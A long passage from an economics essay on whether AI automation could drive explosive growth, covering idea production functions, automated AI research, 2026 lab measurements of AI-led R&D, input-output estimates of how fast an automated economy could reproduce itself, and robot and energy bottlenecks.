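With β = 0.95, diminishing returns would barely slow growth in the first decade, and output would probably reach physical limits long before diminishing returns halved the growth rate. The objection is much stronger if β is 0.8 or lower, and today's economy corresponds to β = 1/3.

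The value of β depends on how much production relies on inputs that can't be reproduced. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If that share stayed constant and machines could do all the work, β would be at least 0.95. Steady technical progress would then be enough to keep growth high, because the long-run growth rate in their model is the rate of technical progress divided by 1 − β. Progress of 1% a year supports growth of 1.5% when β is one third and 20% when it is 0.95. But if machines can't easily substitute for scarce land or energy, those resources' share of income will rise as machines multiply, and growth will slow sooner.

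The Foundation for American Innovation essay also compares AI workers to migrants in Qatar, whose work adds little because their supply is almost unlimited. This comparison describes adding workers to a fixed stock of equipment, but in the AK model equipment grows along with the workforce.

Erdil and Besiroglu answer the objection that the result is fragile mainly by adding research to the model. They calculate that if machines also improve technology, growth can accelerate with β as low as about 0.68. The essay predicts instead that the returns to research will fall towards zero. That disagreement matters for whether growth keeps accelerating, but not for the 30% calculation, which doesn't include research.

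Diminishing returns are a bigger problem for Hanson's doubling times than for 30% growth, because they depend on how much the economy has grown, not on how much time has passed. With β = 0.9, the growth rate halves once output has risen 512-fold, whatever the starting speed. An economy that began by doubling every month would reach that point in about 13 months.

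## When machines also do the research

Better technology can offset those diminishing returns, and an economy that can buy machine workers can also buy machine researchers. The researchers improve technology, which raises output, and the added output pays for more researchers. This is the same loop as in Kremer's model, with machines in place of people.

### The idea production function

Economists represent research with an idea production function, which relates research effort to the pace at which technology improves. A common version is

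growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^h.

As before, A is technology. R is research input (people or machines, with their equipment), and θ is a constant. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent h has the same role as β in Kremer's model. Each 1% improvement in technology slows the progress from a given research effort by about h%.

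If research input grows at a steady rate n, technology can grow steadily only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so technology must grow at (λ/h) × n. The ratio r = λ/h is the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles when research input doubles.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provide the usual estimate for the US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). With λ set to one, their figures imply an r of about 0.32. Doubling research input therefore raises total factor productivity by about 25%, and doubling productivity takes nearly nine times as much research. The estimate describes research done by people and averages over very different fields. For computer chips, the study's figures imply an r of about 5.

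### When growth accelerates

Let X stand for all accumulable inputs and b for the returns to them, the exponent at issue in the knife-edge objection. Output is

Y = A × X^b.

Suppose people put one fixed fraction of output into machines and another into research, nothing wears out, and λ is one. Investment adds to X in proportion to output. By the idea production function, research adds to A^h in proportion to output too. In the long run A^h is therefore proportional to X, which makes A proportional to X^r and output proportional to X^(b+r). The growth rate of X is then proportional to X^(b+r−1), which rises as X grows if

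b + r > 1.

Doubling both machines and research multiplies output by 2^(b+r). If that is more than 2, the economy can expand more in the next round.

The table uses r = 0.32 and assumes that technology and machines already grow in their long-run proportions.

| Returns to accumulable inputs, b | b + r | Each doubling of output, compared with the last | Time from 30% growth to doubling every year | Increase in output by then |
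|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.65 | 44% longer | Never | – |
| 0.68 | 1 | Same length | Never | – |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 7% shorter | 22 years | 8,700 times |
| 0.95 | 1.27 | 14% shorter | 11 years | 97 times |
| 1 | 1.32 | 15% shorter | 10 years | 55 times |

In the first row, machines do all the research but people still do most of the production, and growth fades. So at the economy-wide estimate, automating research is not enough by itself. The second row is the threshold Erdil and Besiroglu calculated. If returns to research fell towards zero, as the Foundation for American Innovation essay predicts, even the last row would give only steady growth.

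The acceleration is also weaker than in Roodman's fit to history, where each doubling is 32% shorter than the last. With b = 1, an economy growing by 30% a year would need another 15 years to reach monthly doublings, and output would have risen about 1.6 million-fold by then. Growth would probably hit physical limits before that point. Research with returns this low can sustain explosive growth, but it is unlikely to produce Hanson's doubling times.

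### A network of research sectors

Returns may be much higher in the fields that make AI better. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, replace the single stock of technology with a network of sectors, including software, hardware and general technology, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better software gets more research out of each chip, and better chips run more software. Besides this technological feedback there is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

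A stripped-down version, simpler than the paper's own model, shows how the parts add up. Define AI research capacity as software quality × chip quality × spending on chips, and hold the number of human researchers fixed. If machines do a fraction f of the research in a sector with returns r, and people and machines combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, each doubling of capacity produces f × r doublings of that sector's technology. Better general technology also raises output, by one and a half times as many doublings once ordinary capital has caught up, and the extra output buys more chips. Growth is explosive if

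(f × r in software) + (f × r in hardware) + 1.5 × (f × r in general technology) > 1.

The table takes returns of 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology from Bloom and colleagues. The returns in software are only illustrative.

| Returns in software | Software research automated | Other research automated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 5% | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 5% | 0.99 |
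| 0.7 | 100% | 5% | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |

Automating 5% of research outside software can push the sum past the threshold, and nearly all of that effect comes from hardware. Leaving 10% of software research to people can bring the sum back below the threshold. In the last row, software research alone is enough for explosive growth, even with a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the other sectors produced a singularity, in which growth tends towards infinity, within six years. They also report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough.

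The six-year figure depends most on the returns to software research and on how much of that research machines can do. Neither is well known, and in the simplified version a small change in either can move the sum across the threshold. The historical trends also come from a period when spending on chips grew rapidly, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from better ideas rather than larger experiments. If experiments mattered more, the returns to adding researchers alone would be lower.

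### Bottlenecks in research

The economist Benjamin Jones offers a way to check claims of this kind field by field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025), he shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks.

If a project consists of tasks that must be done one after another, and AI does a share s of the work p times as fast as people, the whole project goes 1 / (1 − s + s/p) times as fast. With AI doing 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project speeds up 5.3-fold. If the AI were a thousand times as fast as people, the project would speed up only 9.9-fold, because the remaining tenth would still take as long as before. If AI does only half the work, the project can't go more than twice as fast, however fast the AI is.

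Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into choosing a question, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. A bottleneck at any stage can limit the productivity of the whole process. In their model, they assume that human judgment will remain indispensable for about the next decade, but they acknowledge that AI could eventually acquire it. They would call even a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

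Oettl points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) that drugs and chips need physical tests, while almost every stage of software research takes place on a computer. This supports choosing software as the first sector to automate fully. It also makes the hardware term in the table less certain, since better chip designs still have to be made in a factory.

Even purely digital research may not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Unlike a second copy of a factory, a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds nothing. The usual idea production function allows for some duplication through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell, now head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological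 singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

He therefore adds a second limit, the ability to divide research among many workers and combine the results. The pace depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this ability. If the ability improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than technology improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever.

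AI research has two obvious limits on how much work can be done in parallel. Steps within a training run have to wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run shorter. If a line of research needs ten experiments in sequence and each takes a month, it takes ten months whether there are a hundred researchers or a million. The researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

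Trammell doesn't claim that these limits will prevent an explosion. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs without years of training, which could let them work together in far larger numbers than people can. At present they also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and a Bohr. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. He proposes giving a fixed research problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents and recording when extra agents stop helping.

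Chips are a related constraint, because more AI researchers and more experiments both require more of them. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that staff at the AI company Anthropic would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to double in speed. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require a boost roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which Redwood interprets as about a 40-fold speed-up of labour. Both estimates imply that most of the gain from faster researchers does not become faster AI progress, but they differ widely on how much is lost.

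### What laboratories measured in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. Anthropic released such figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

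According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. "Leading" means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. The share of work Claude led had been below 1% in February. By August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

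Claude both did the work and judged it, so the exact share may be inaccurate. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is harder to explain by lenient judging, unless the judging also changed.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI 2026), published in September, reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this counts the running time of all agents, including several at once, so it doesn't mean that agents produced three times as much research as people. OpenAI also found that people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

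OpenAI's November figures, which EconoTimes summarised in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), cover tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours for a person | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours for a person | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Such uneven performance makes bottlenecks likely. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and, along with computing power, to become the main limits on progress.

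None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. The evaluation group METR tried to measure that at Anthropic, where it had about eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

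METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace, and AI made it roughly 60% faster than that. This is a large effect for a technology that led almost none of the work in February. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard to check.

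METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One faster year could come from a feedback loop that keeps strengthening or from a single jump in research speed, after which ideas go on getting harder to find. To show that the acceleration compounds, someone would have to find that the growth rate is still rising after AI agents have largely finished spreading through the laboratories.

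### From faster AI research to faster growth

Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily increase world product. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals, but most jobs also include tasks with vaguer goals. *Our latest work* (Epoch AI) reports that when Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its general index of capabilities.

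AI is still a small part of the economy. If businesses spent 1% of world output on AI services, doubling what each dollar of AI buys would raise output by about 0.7%. The effect grows as AI takes over more kinds of work, which depends on what AI can do, how fast the models improve, and how quickly firms adopt them.

The laboratories have accelerated research on AI, which is a small part of all research. Suppose that AI doubled research effort in every field at once, and that productivity would otherwise have grown by 1% a year. With returns of 0.32, productivity growth would jump to 2%, but half of the extra growth would be gone after 13 years as ideas got harder to find. Productivity would eventually be nearly 25% higher than it would have been without the doubling. Keeping growth at 2% would require research effort to grow twice as fast as before, which a growing population of machine researchers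 might provide.

New ideas then have to reach production. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that rich countries have added many researchers, and argues that ideas will still face barriers to implementation. Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.9% to output over ten years leaves out AI's effect on science. Agrawal and his co-authors report that Acemoglu thought large changes to science unlikely within that period. The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against extending that view to AI research, but the gains from a better battery or robot arm still arrive only as fast as factories can make the new batteries and arms.

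## How fast factories and robots could reproduce themselves

If machines did all the work, an economy's growth would depend on how long its mines, mills, factories and power stations took to produce a second set of themselves.

### From one good to 400 industries

The simplest case is the AK model with everything reinvested. Suppose machines are the only product and also serve as the raw material, so that production uses up a share a of output. If b is the capital needed for one unit of yearly output and d is again the fraction of capital that wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at a rate of

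g = (1 − a) / b − d.

For example, machines worth $1 million might each year produce new machines worth $1 million, use up $400,000 of that as parts and materials, and lose $100,000 of their own value to wear. The growth rate is then 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.4 years.

When an economy makes more than one good, its growth also depends on how its capital is divided between industries. Suppose that making one machine a year takes workshops worth half a machine and power stations worth one and a half machines. Each machine produced per year then requires two machines' worth of capital, so the economy can again grow at 0.5 a year if three-quarters of its capital is in power stations. Halving the workshop capital needed would raise growth only to 0.57, while halving the power station capital needed would raise it to 0.8.

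The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the maximum growth rate of an economy with any number of goods. The calculation requires data on what each industry uses, which governments publish as input-output tables. An entry might give the electricity, ore or machining that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

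If x is the list of every industry's yearly output, a fully reinvesting economy has to satisfy

x = A × x + D × x + g × B × x.

Table A lists the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, table D lists the replacements for its worn-out capital, and table B lists the capital it holds. All industries can expand in step at only one growth rate, g, which is the maximum reproduction rate.

### A doubling in about a year

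Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated this rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US tables for 2017, which distinguish 398 industries, and added one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. He assumed that production methods stay as they were in 2017, except that robots and AI replace all the workers.

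If equipment is used as much as it is now, the economy can grow at 0.56 a year and double in 1.2 years. But most plants stand idle for much of the week. If they ran day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance, growth would be 0.79 a year. The table adds costs and delays one at a time.

| Included in the calculation | Growth rate, present use | Growth rate, emergency use | Doubling time, emergency use |
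|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| + robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| + twice the capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| + construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| + consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

These rates are far above anything in economic history, mainly because almost nobody today tries to make the economy copy itself. People consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment replaces worn-out capital. At the maximum rate, machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%.

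The rates are also higher than the 29% a year that full reinvestment would allow if every machine worker needed today's equipment. The 29% figure is based on $70 trillion of capital, but Binder counts only about $34 trillion because factories can multiply without houses.

Delays matter because a half-built factory ties up materials that could have been producing something. Binder assumes that materials wait an average of six months in a building under construction. This corresponds to a factory that takes about a year to build, since materials arrive throughout construction and wait about half that time on average. Most factories take one to two years, although Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days.

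As in Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, delays limit very fast growth more than moderate growth. If capital produces m times its own value each year but starts work only after T years, the growth rate satisfies

g = m × e^(−g × T).

With a six-month delay, an m of 0.8 gives growth of 0.59 and an m of 8 gives 2.4, so machinery that is ten times as productive makes the economy grow only about four times as fast.

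The last row of the table depends on how much people choose to consume. Binder uses the standard formula (g − ρ) / η for growth, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, so the choice of η alone can halve the growth rate. He thinks competition would push saving higher, because a country that reinvested everything would soon outproduce one that reinvested half.

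In his August essay, Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This is about twice the doubling time at emergency use, ignoring delays and mining costs. Starting from his growth rate of 0.59 per year, which includes both, the economy would double in a little over two years.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Faster growth would use up the best deposits sooner. Average copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take roughly as much copper as has ever been mined. But mining is a small industry, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Aluminium could also replace copper in many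 electrical uses.

Oil is a much tighter constraint. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

The third row of the table is meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch to other energy sources, but Binder's separate figures for an all-electric economy are lower. At emergency use and projected 2030 costs, they are 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.70 in the table.

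Binder did not add delays to these figures. With the delays in the table, the growth rate is about 0.40 to 0.44 per year, or a doubling every 19 to 21 months if none of the output is consumed. Growth on solar power would probably be slower, since four hours of storage can't supply electricity through the night, as Binder accepted when a reader raised it. A doubling every year with present technology therefore depends on fossil fuels.

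### Why the first doubling takes longer

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right proportions, and today's economy doesn't. In the example with two industries, suppose the power stations are worth 150 machines but the workshops produce only five machines a year. The workshops would take thirty years to double the power supply, so they would have to expand first. If they kept the machines they made, they could double every four months until electricity ran short.

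A short formula gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Suppose investors divert a fraction i of today's output into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. If capital is worth k years of output, the new sector matches the old economy after

t = ln(1 + g × k / i) / g.

With g at 0.6 and k at 3, this is 4.5 years if investors divert 13% of output, roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital. If they divert only 0.1%, it is 12.5 years. Cutting investment 130-fold less than triples the time, because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output.

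Binder also modelled the transition industry by industry, using coarser tables with 71 industries and keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. In this model, machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Energy grows most slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. Because everything else needs energy, he treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

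| Energy output | Present equipment use | Emergency use | Emergency use, with half-year delays and up to half of output invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Second doubling | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |

The first two columns assume no delays and no growth in consumption, so the last column is the most realistic. Saving more than about 70% of output would not speed up the first doubling, because the limit is how fast machinery makers can expand.

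The model starts when machines can already do every job. Binder mentions two effects that could change the result: investors and builders may need time to learn how to use the new machines, and earlier automation may already have enlarged the relevant industries.

### Other methods of production

The 2017 methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and capital is cheap. With robots, labor would be cheap and capital expensive. Binder estimated how fast the economy could grow if it changed its methods to suit, without any new inventions. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

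The best-supported change is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices and payroll departments. With delays included, this raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88.

Another way to grow faster is to return to older methods. The US economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms kept replacing workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers ties up less capital per ton than a 2017 mill with five, so it is better if workers cost almost nothing. Binder found 97 goods he could compare across the decades and let each use its cheapest method from any of five years. If only goods measured in physical units, such as tons, can switch methods, and offices are also removed, the growth rate is 1.12.

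Rates near 2 also require cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, which makes sense when the economy will be much larger next year. The estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

These gains may be hard to achieve without fossil fuels. Ignoring delays, an economy without offices can grow at a rate of 1.15 a year with today's energy supply, but only 0.48 with present-day solar panels. A large solar plant takes about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as is used by all the industries involved in building it, and an economy that depends on such plants cannot grow faster than the plants can replace themselves.

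A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, made a similar objection, citing payback times of one to four years for solar panels. Another reader replied that physics allows faster doubling than current panels do, since duckweed grows on sunlight and doubles within days.

Binder later outlined a hypothetical solar power system designed to reproduce quickly. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, one year would be enough. His panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, unrolled on the ground and held down with steel staples. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Counting the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them, it could double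 every 16 days at best. Without the batteries or the long line, the doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days.

This calculation assumes a design that nobody has built. The panels use perovskites, a class of light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers have not yet deployed at scale. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Even if energy were free, the economy without offices could grow at a rate of only about 1.5 a year, doubling every five and a half months, until someone found much faster ways to make steel, machine tools, robots and chips.

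### From yearly to weekly doublings

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three stages on the path from today's factories to doubling times of days.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. The essay estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by doubling the number of manual workers as office jobs disappear. This looks too high. Using research on differences between plants, Binder estimates that better management could close only about a third of the gap between average and top performers. Doubling the number of manual workers would also double output only if they had twice as much equipment.

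Robots then replace the workers, and the number of robots doubles about once a year. Forethought reaches this figure in two ways. First, US manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of capital, which implies a doubling time of two years, or less with better management and round-the-clock operation. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, and building new factories lengthens the doubling time to about a year. Forethought's estimate agrees with Binder's but is only partly independent of it, since the essay credits him with suggesting the first method.

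Both methods assume that all output goes into more robots and factories. A reply defending the essay in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion* acknowledges this and adds that each doubling would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80% of output.

Growth then speeds up as robots become cheaper. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed fraction each time production doubles. The essay predicts that the cost of a robot will halve with every one to five doublings of the robot population, and each halving doubles the growth rate. The table shows what this implies if the robot population initially doubles once a year.

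| Doublings of robots needed to halve their cost | Increase in robots before monthly doublings | Time until then | Increase in robots before weekly doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 times | 1.3 years | 52 times |
| 3 | 1,700 times | 4 years | 140,000 times |
| 5 | 250,000 times | 6.6 years | 380 million times |

The middle row uses the rate of learning in the US economy as a whole. At that rate, the doubling time falls from a year to a month in four years, but only if costs keep falling at the same pace while the number of robots grows 1,700-fold.

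Forethought argues that there is room for far more growth than that, because fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when its essay appeared and sunlight could power a billion times as many. But starting from the number of robots makes this growth look easier than it is. Robot makers would get plenty of practice in going from 100,000 robots to a billion, while steelworks and power stations may grow only a few times larger, so their builders would learn correspondingly less. Forethought concedes that any kind of capital that improves more slowly could hold back the rest.

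The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things on a very small scale. The evidence that these machines could double in number in days or weeks comes from animals. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. Both show that physics allows something with a brain to copy itself that fast from food and air. Neither can build a chip factory, so they are weak evidence about an economy. The essay originally described these figures as an upper bound. After a reader objected that engineers might outdo evolution, that description was withdrawn in a reply, which said that the true limit could be faster or slower.

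### Gears, chips and dollars

Input-output tables can hide a shortage of one essential part. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd uses their weight to estimate how many robots the same factories could make. If a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, a robot weighs 80, and half the capacity is lost in conversion, the factories could make more than 800 million robots a year.

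In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated robot production from the supply of parts instead. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire output of the scarcest kinds of reducer, they could build about 500,000 robots a year, less than a thousandth of the estimate based on the weight of cars.

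A shortage like this needn't last. Reducers don't require clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could expand output ten- to thirtyfold if demand suddenly soared. They imagine such a surge at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories. In that scenario, companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, up from about 16,000 in 2025. In Binder's model, the number of robots in use passes 20 million about four years after full automation, which is fast but not far from these figures.

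Advanced chips would be harder to scale up. A reader of Binder's series suggested that they might be the main bottleneck, because making them takes extremely complex equipment with long delivery times. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for the delays by expanding sooner. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a broad industry category might hide the problem. The small share is only somewhat reassuring, because reducers are also a small part of the economy.

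Another obstacle is replacing the skills of the people who run chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, since so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Ajeya Cotra replies that companies will have strong commercial reasons to train AI on this work, and that future systems may also learn quickly by trial and error.

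The tables are also in dollars, although growth depends on physical quantities. If each row contains a single product, this doesn't affect the calculated growth rate, just as switching from tons to kilograms wouldn't. But if a row mixes products that can't replace one another, such as cheap chips for washing machines and the most advanced chips for AI, the calculation wrongly treats a dollar of either as equally useful.

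Merging industries doesn't seem to inflate the result, since the maximum rate at present equipment use falls from 0.56 to 0.53 when the table has 71 industries instead of 398. But both tables combine all kinds of chips, so neither can show a shortage of advanced ones.

### Robots that don't exist yet

For his main figures, Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, replacing about four people. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. He adds about $3,300 of computing for each worker replaced. That is well below Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000, partly because he counts only the hours that a person works.

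No one sells such a robot. Unitree's child-sized humanoid costs about $13,500, but it can't do most human jobs. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. These prices reflect small production runs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that mass production should bring the price below $100,000, because a robot uses much the same materials as a car.

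If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the growth rate falls by about 40%, from 0.56 to 0.33 per year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. His August essay says that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which understates his own result. Even so, the economy would still grow faster than any in history.

Durability may matter as much as price. Lee points out that even a cheap robot makes no economic sense if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. He also doubts that current robot hands can match human touch. Cotra thinks the main weakness of today's robots is their control, which better AI would fix. If she is right, mass production could start soon after AI becomes capable enough. Lee expects the step from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, reliable robots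 to take 10 to 20 years.

Binder's growth rates are not forecasts. Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *The AI Industrial Explosion* partly agrees, saying that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

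Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI and robots could maintain and expand themselves without any human help. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. One of his reasons is that robots may be unable to do the last 1% of many jobs, from mining to repairing cables in crawl spaces, so a person would still have to be there.

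## How tasks that resist automation hold output back

The steps that people still do limit how much AI can speed up a research project. Many economists expect the same limit to apply to the whole economy, a view compatible with rapid progress in AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

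Computers are the usual precedent. Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. People have not become 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. US growth stayed at roughly 2% a year over that period.

### Substitutes within a task, complements between tasks

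Economists usually make this argument with a task model. Production consists of many tasks, such as tilling soil or painting cars, and either people or machines can do each one. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, as in Hanson's model, so employers choose whichever is cheaper. A task is automated when employers switch from people to machines.

Different tasks can't easily replace each other. For example, extra paint doesn't make up for a missing engine. The model combines the tasks with the CES formula and sets σ, which measures how readily one task replaces another, below one. Capital and labour are better substitutes than σ alone would imply, because employers also assign more tasks to machines as machines get cheaper.

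Jones calls the tasks in such an economy weak links. His main illustration, which *Conversable Economist* retells in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had become brittle in the cold, although the rest of the shuttle was far more sophisticated. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer, whose population model appeared earlier, to build a theory of economic development around such failures.

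In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how weak links affect an economy over time. Suppose 100 workers produce goods and care, which people always want in equal amounts, and each worker can produce one unit of either per year. Fifty work on each, so output is 50 units of each. If workers who make goods become ten times as productive, about nine people can make the goods while 91 provide care. Output rises to about 91 units of each, a gain of 82%. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%, because almost everyone already works in care. Goods also become a small part of the economy because so few people are needed to make them. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

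Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined the cost disease with automation. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over new tasks, but it falls as machines multiply, because the price of their work drops and people spend a smaller share of their money on it. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and the two effects eventually balance. Machines end up doing almost everything, but only about a third of all income goes to capital, and the other two thirds goes to people for the vanishing fraction of tasks they still do.

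Growth in this economy comes from concentrating people on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, output per person eventually grows at

x / (1 − σ).

With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4% a year, close to the actual US record. Growth of 30% a year would require the set of tasks that people do to halve every 3.8 years, and doubling every month would require it to halve about every six weeks, assuming that investment could keep up. So growth can be fast while people still do some of the work, as long as their set of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough.

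### How much past growth came from automation

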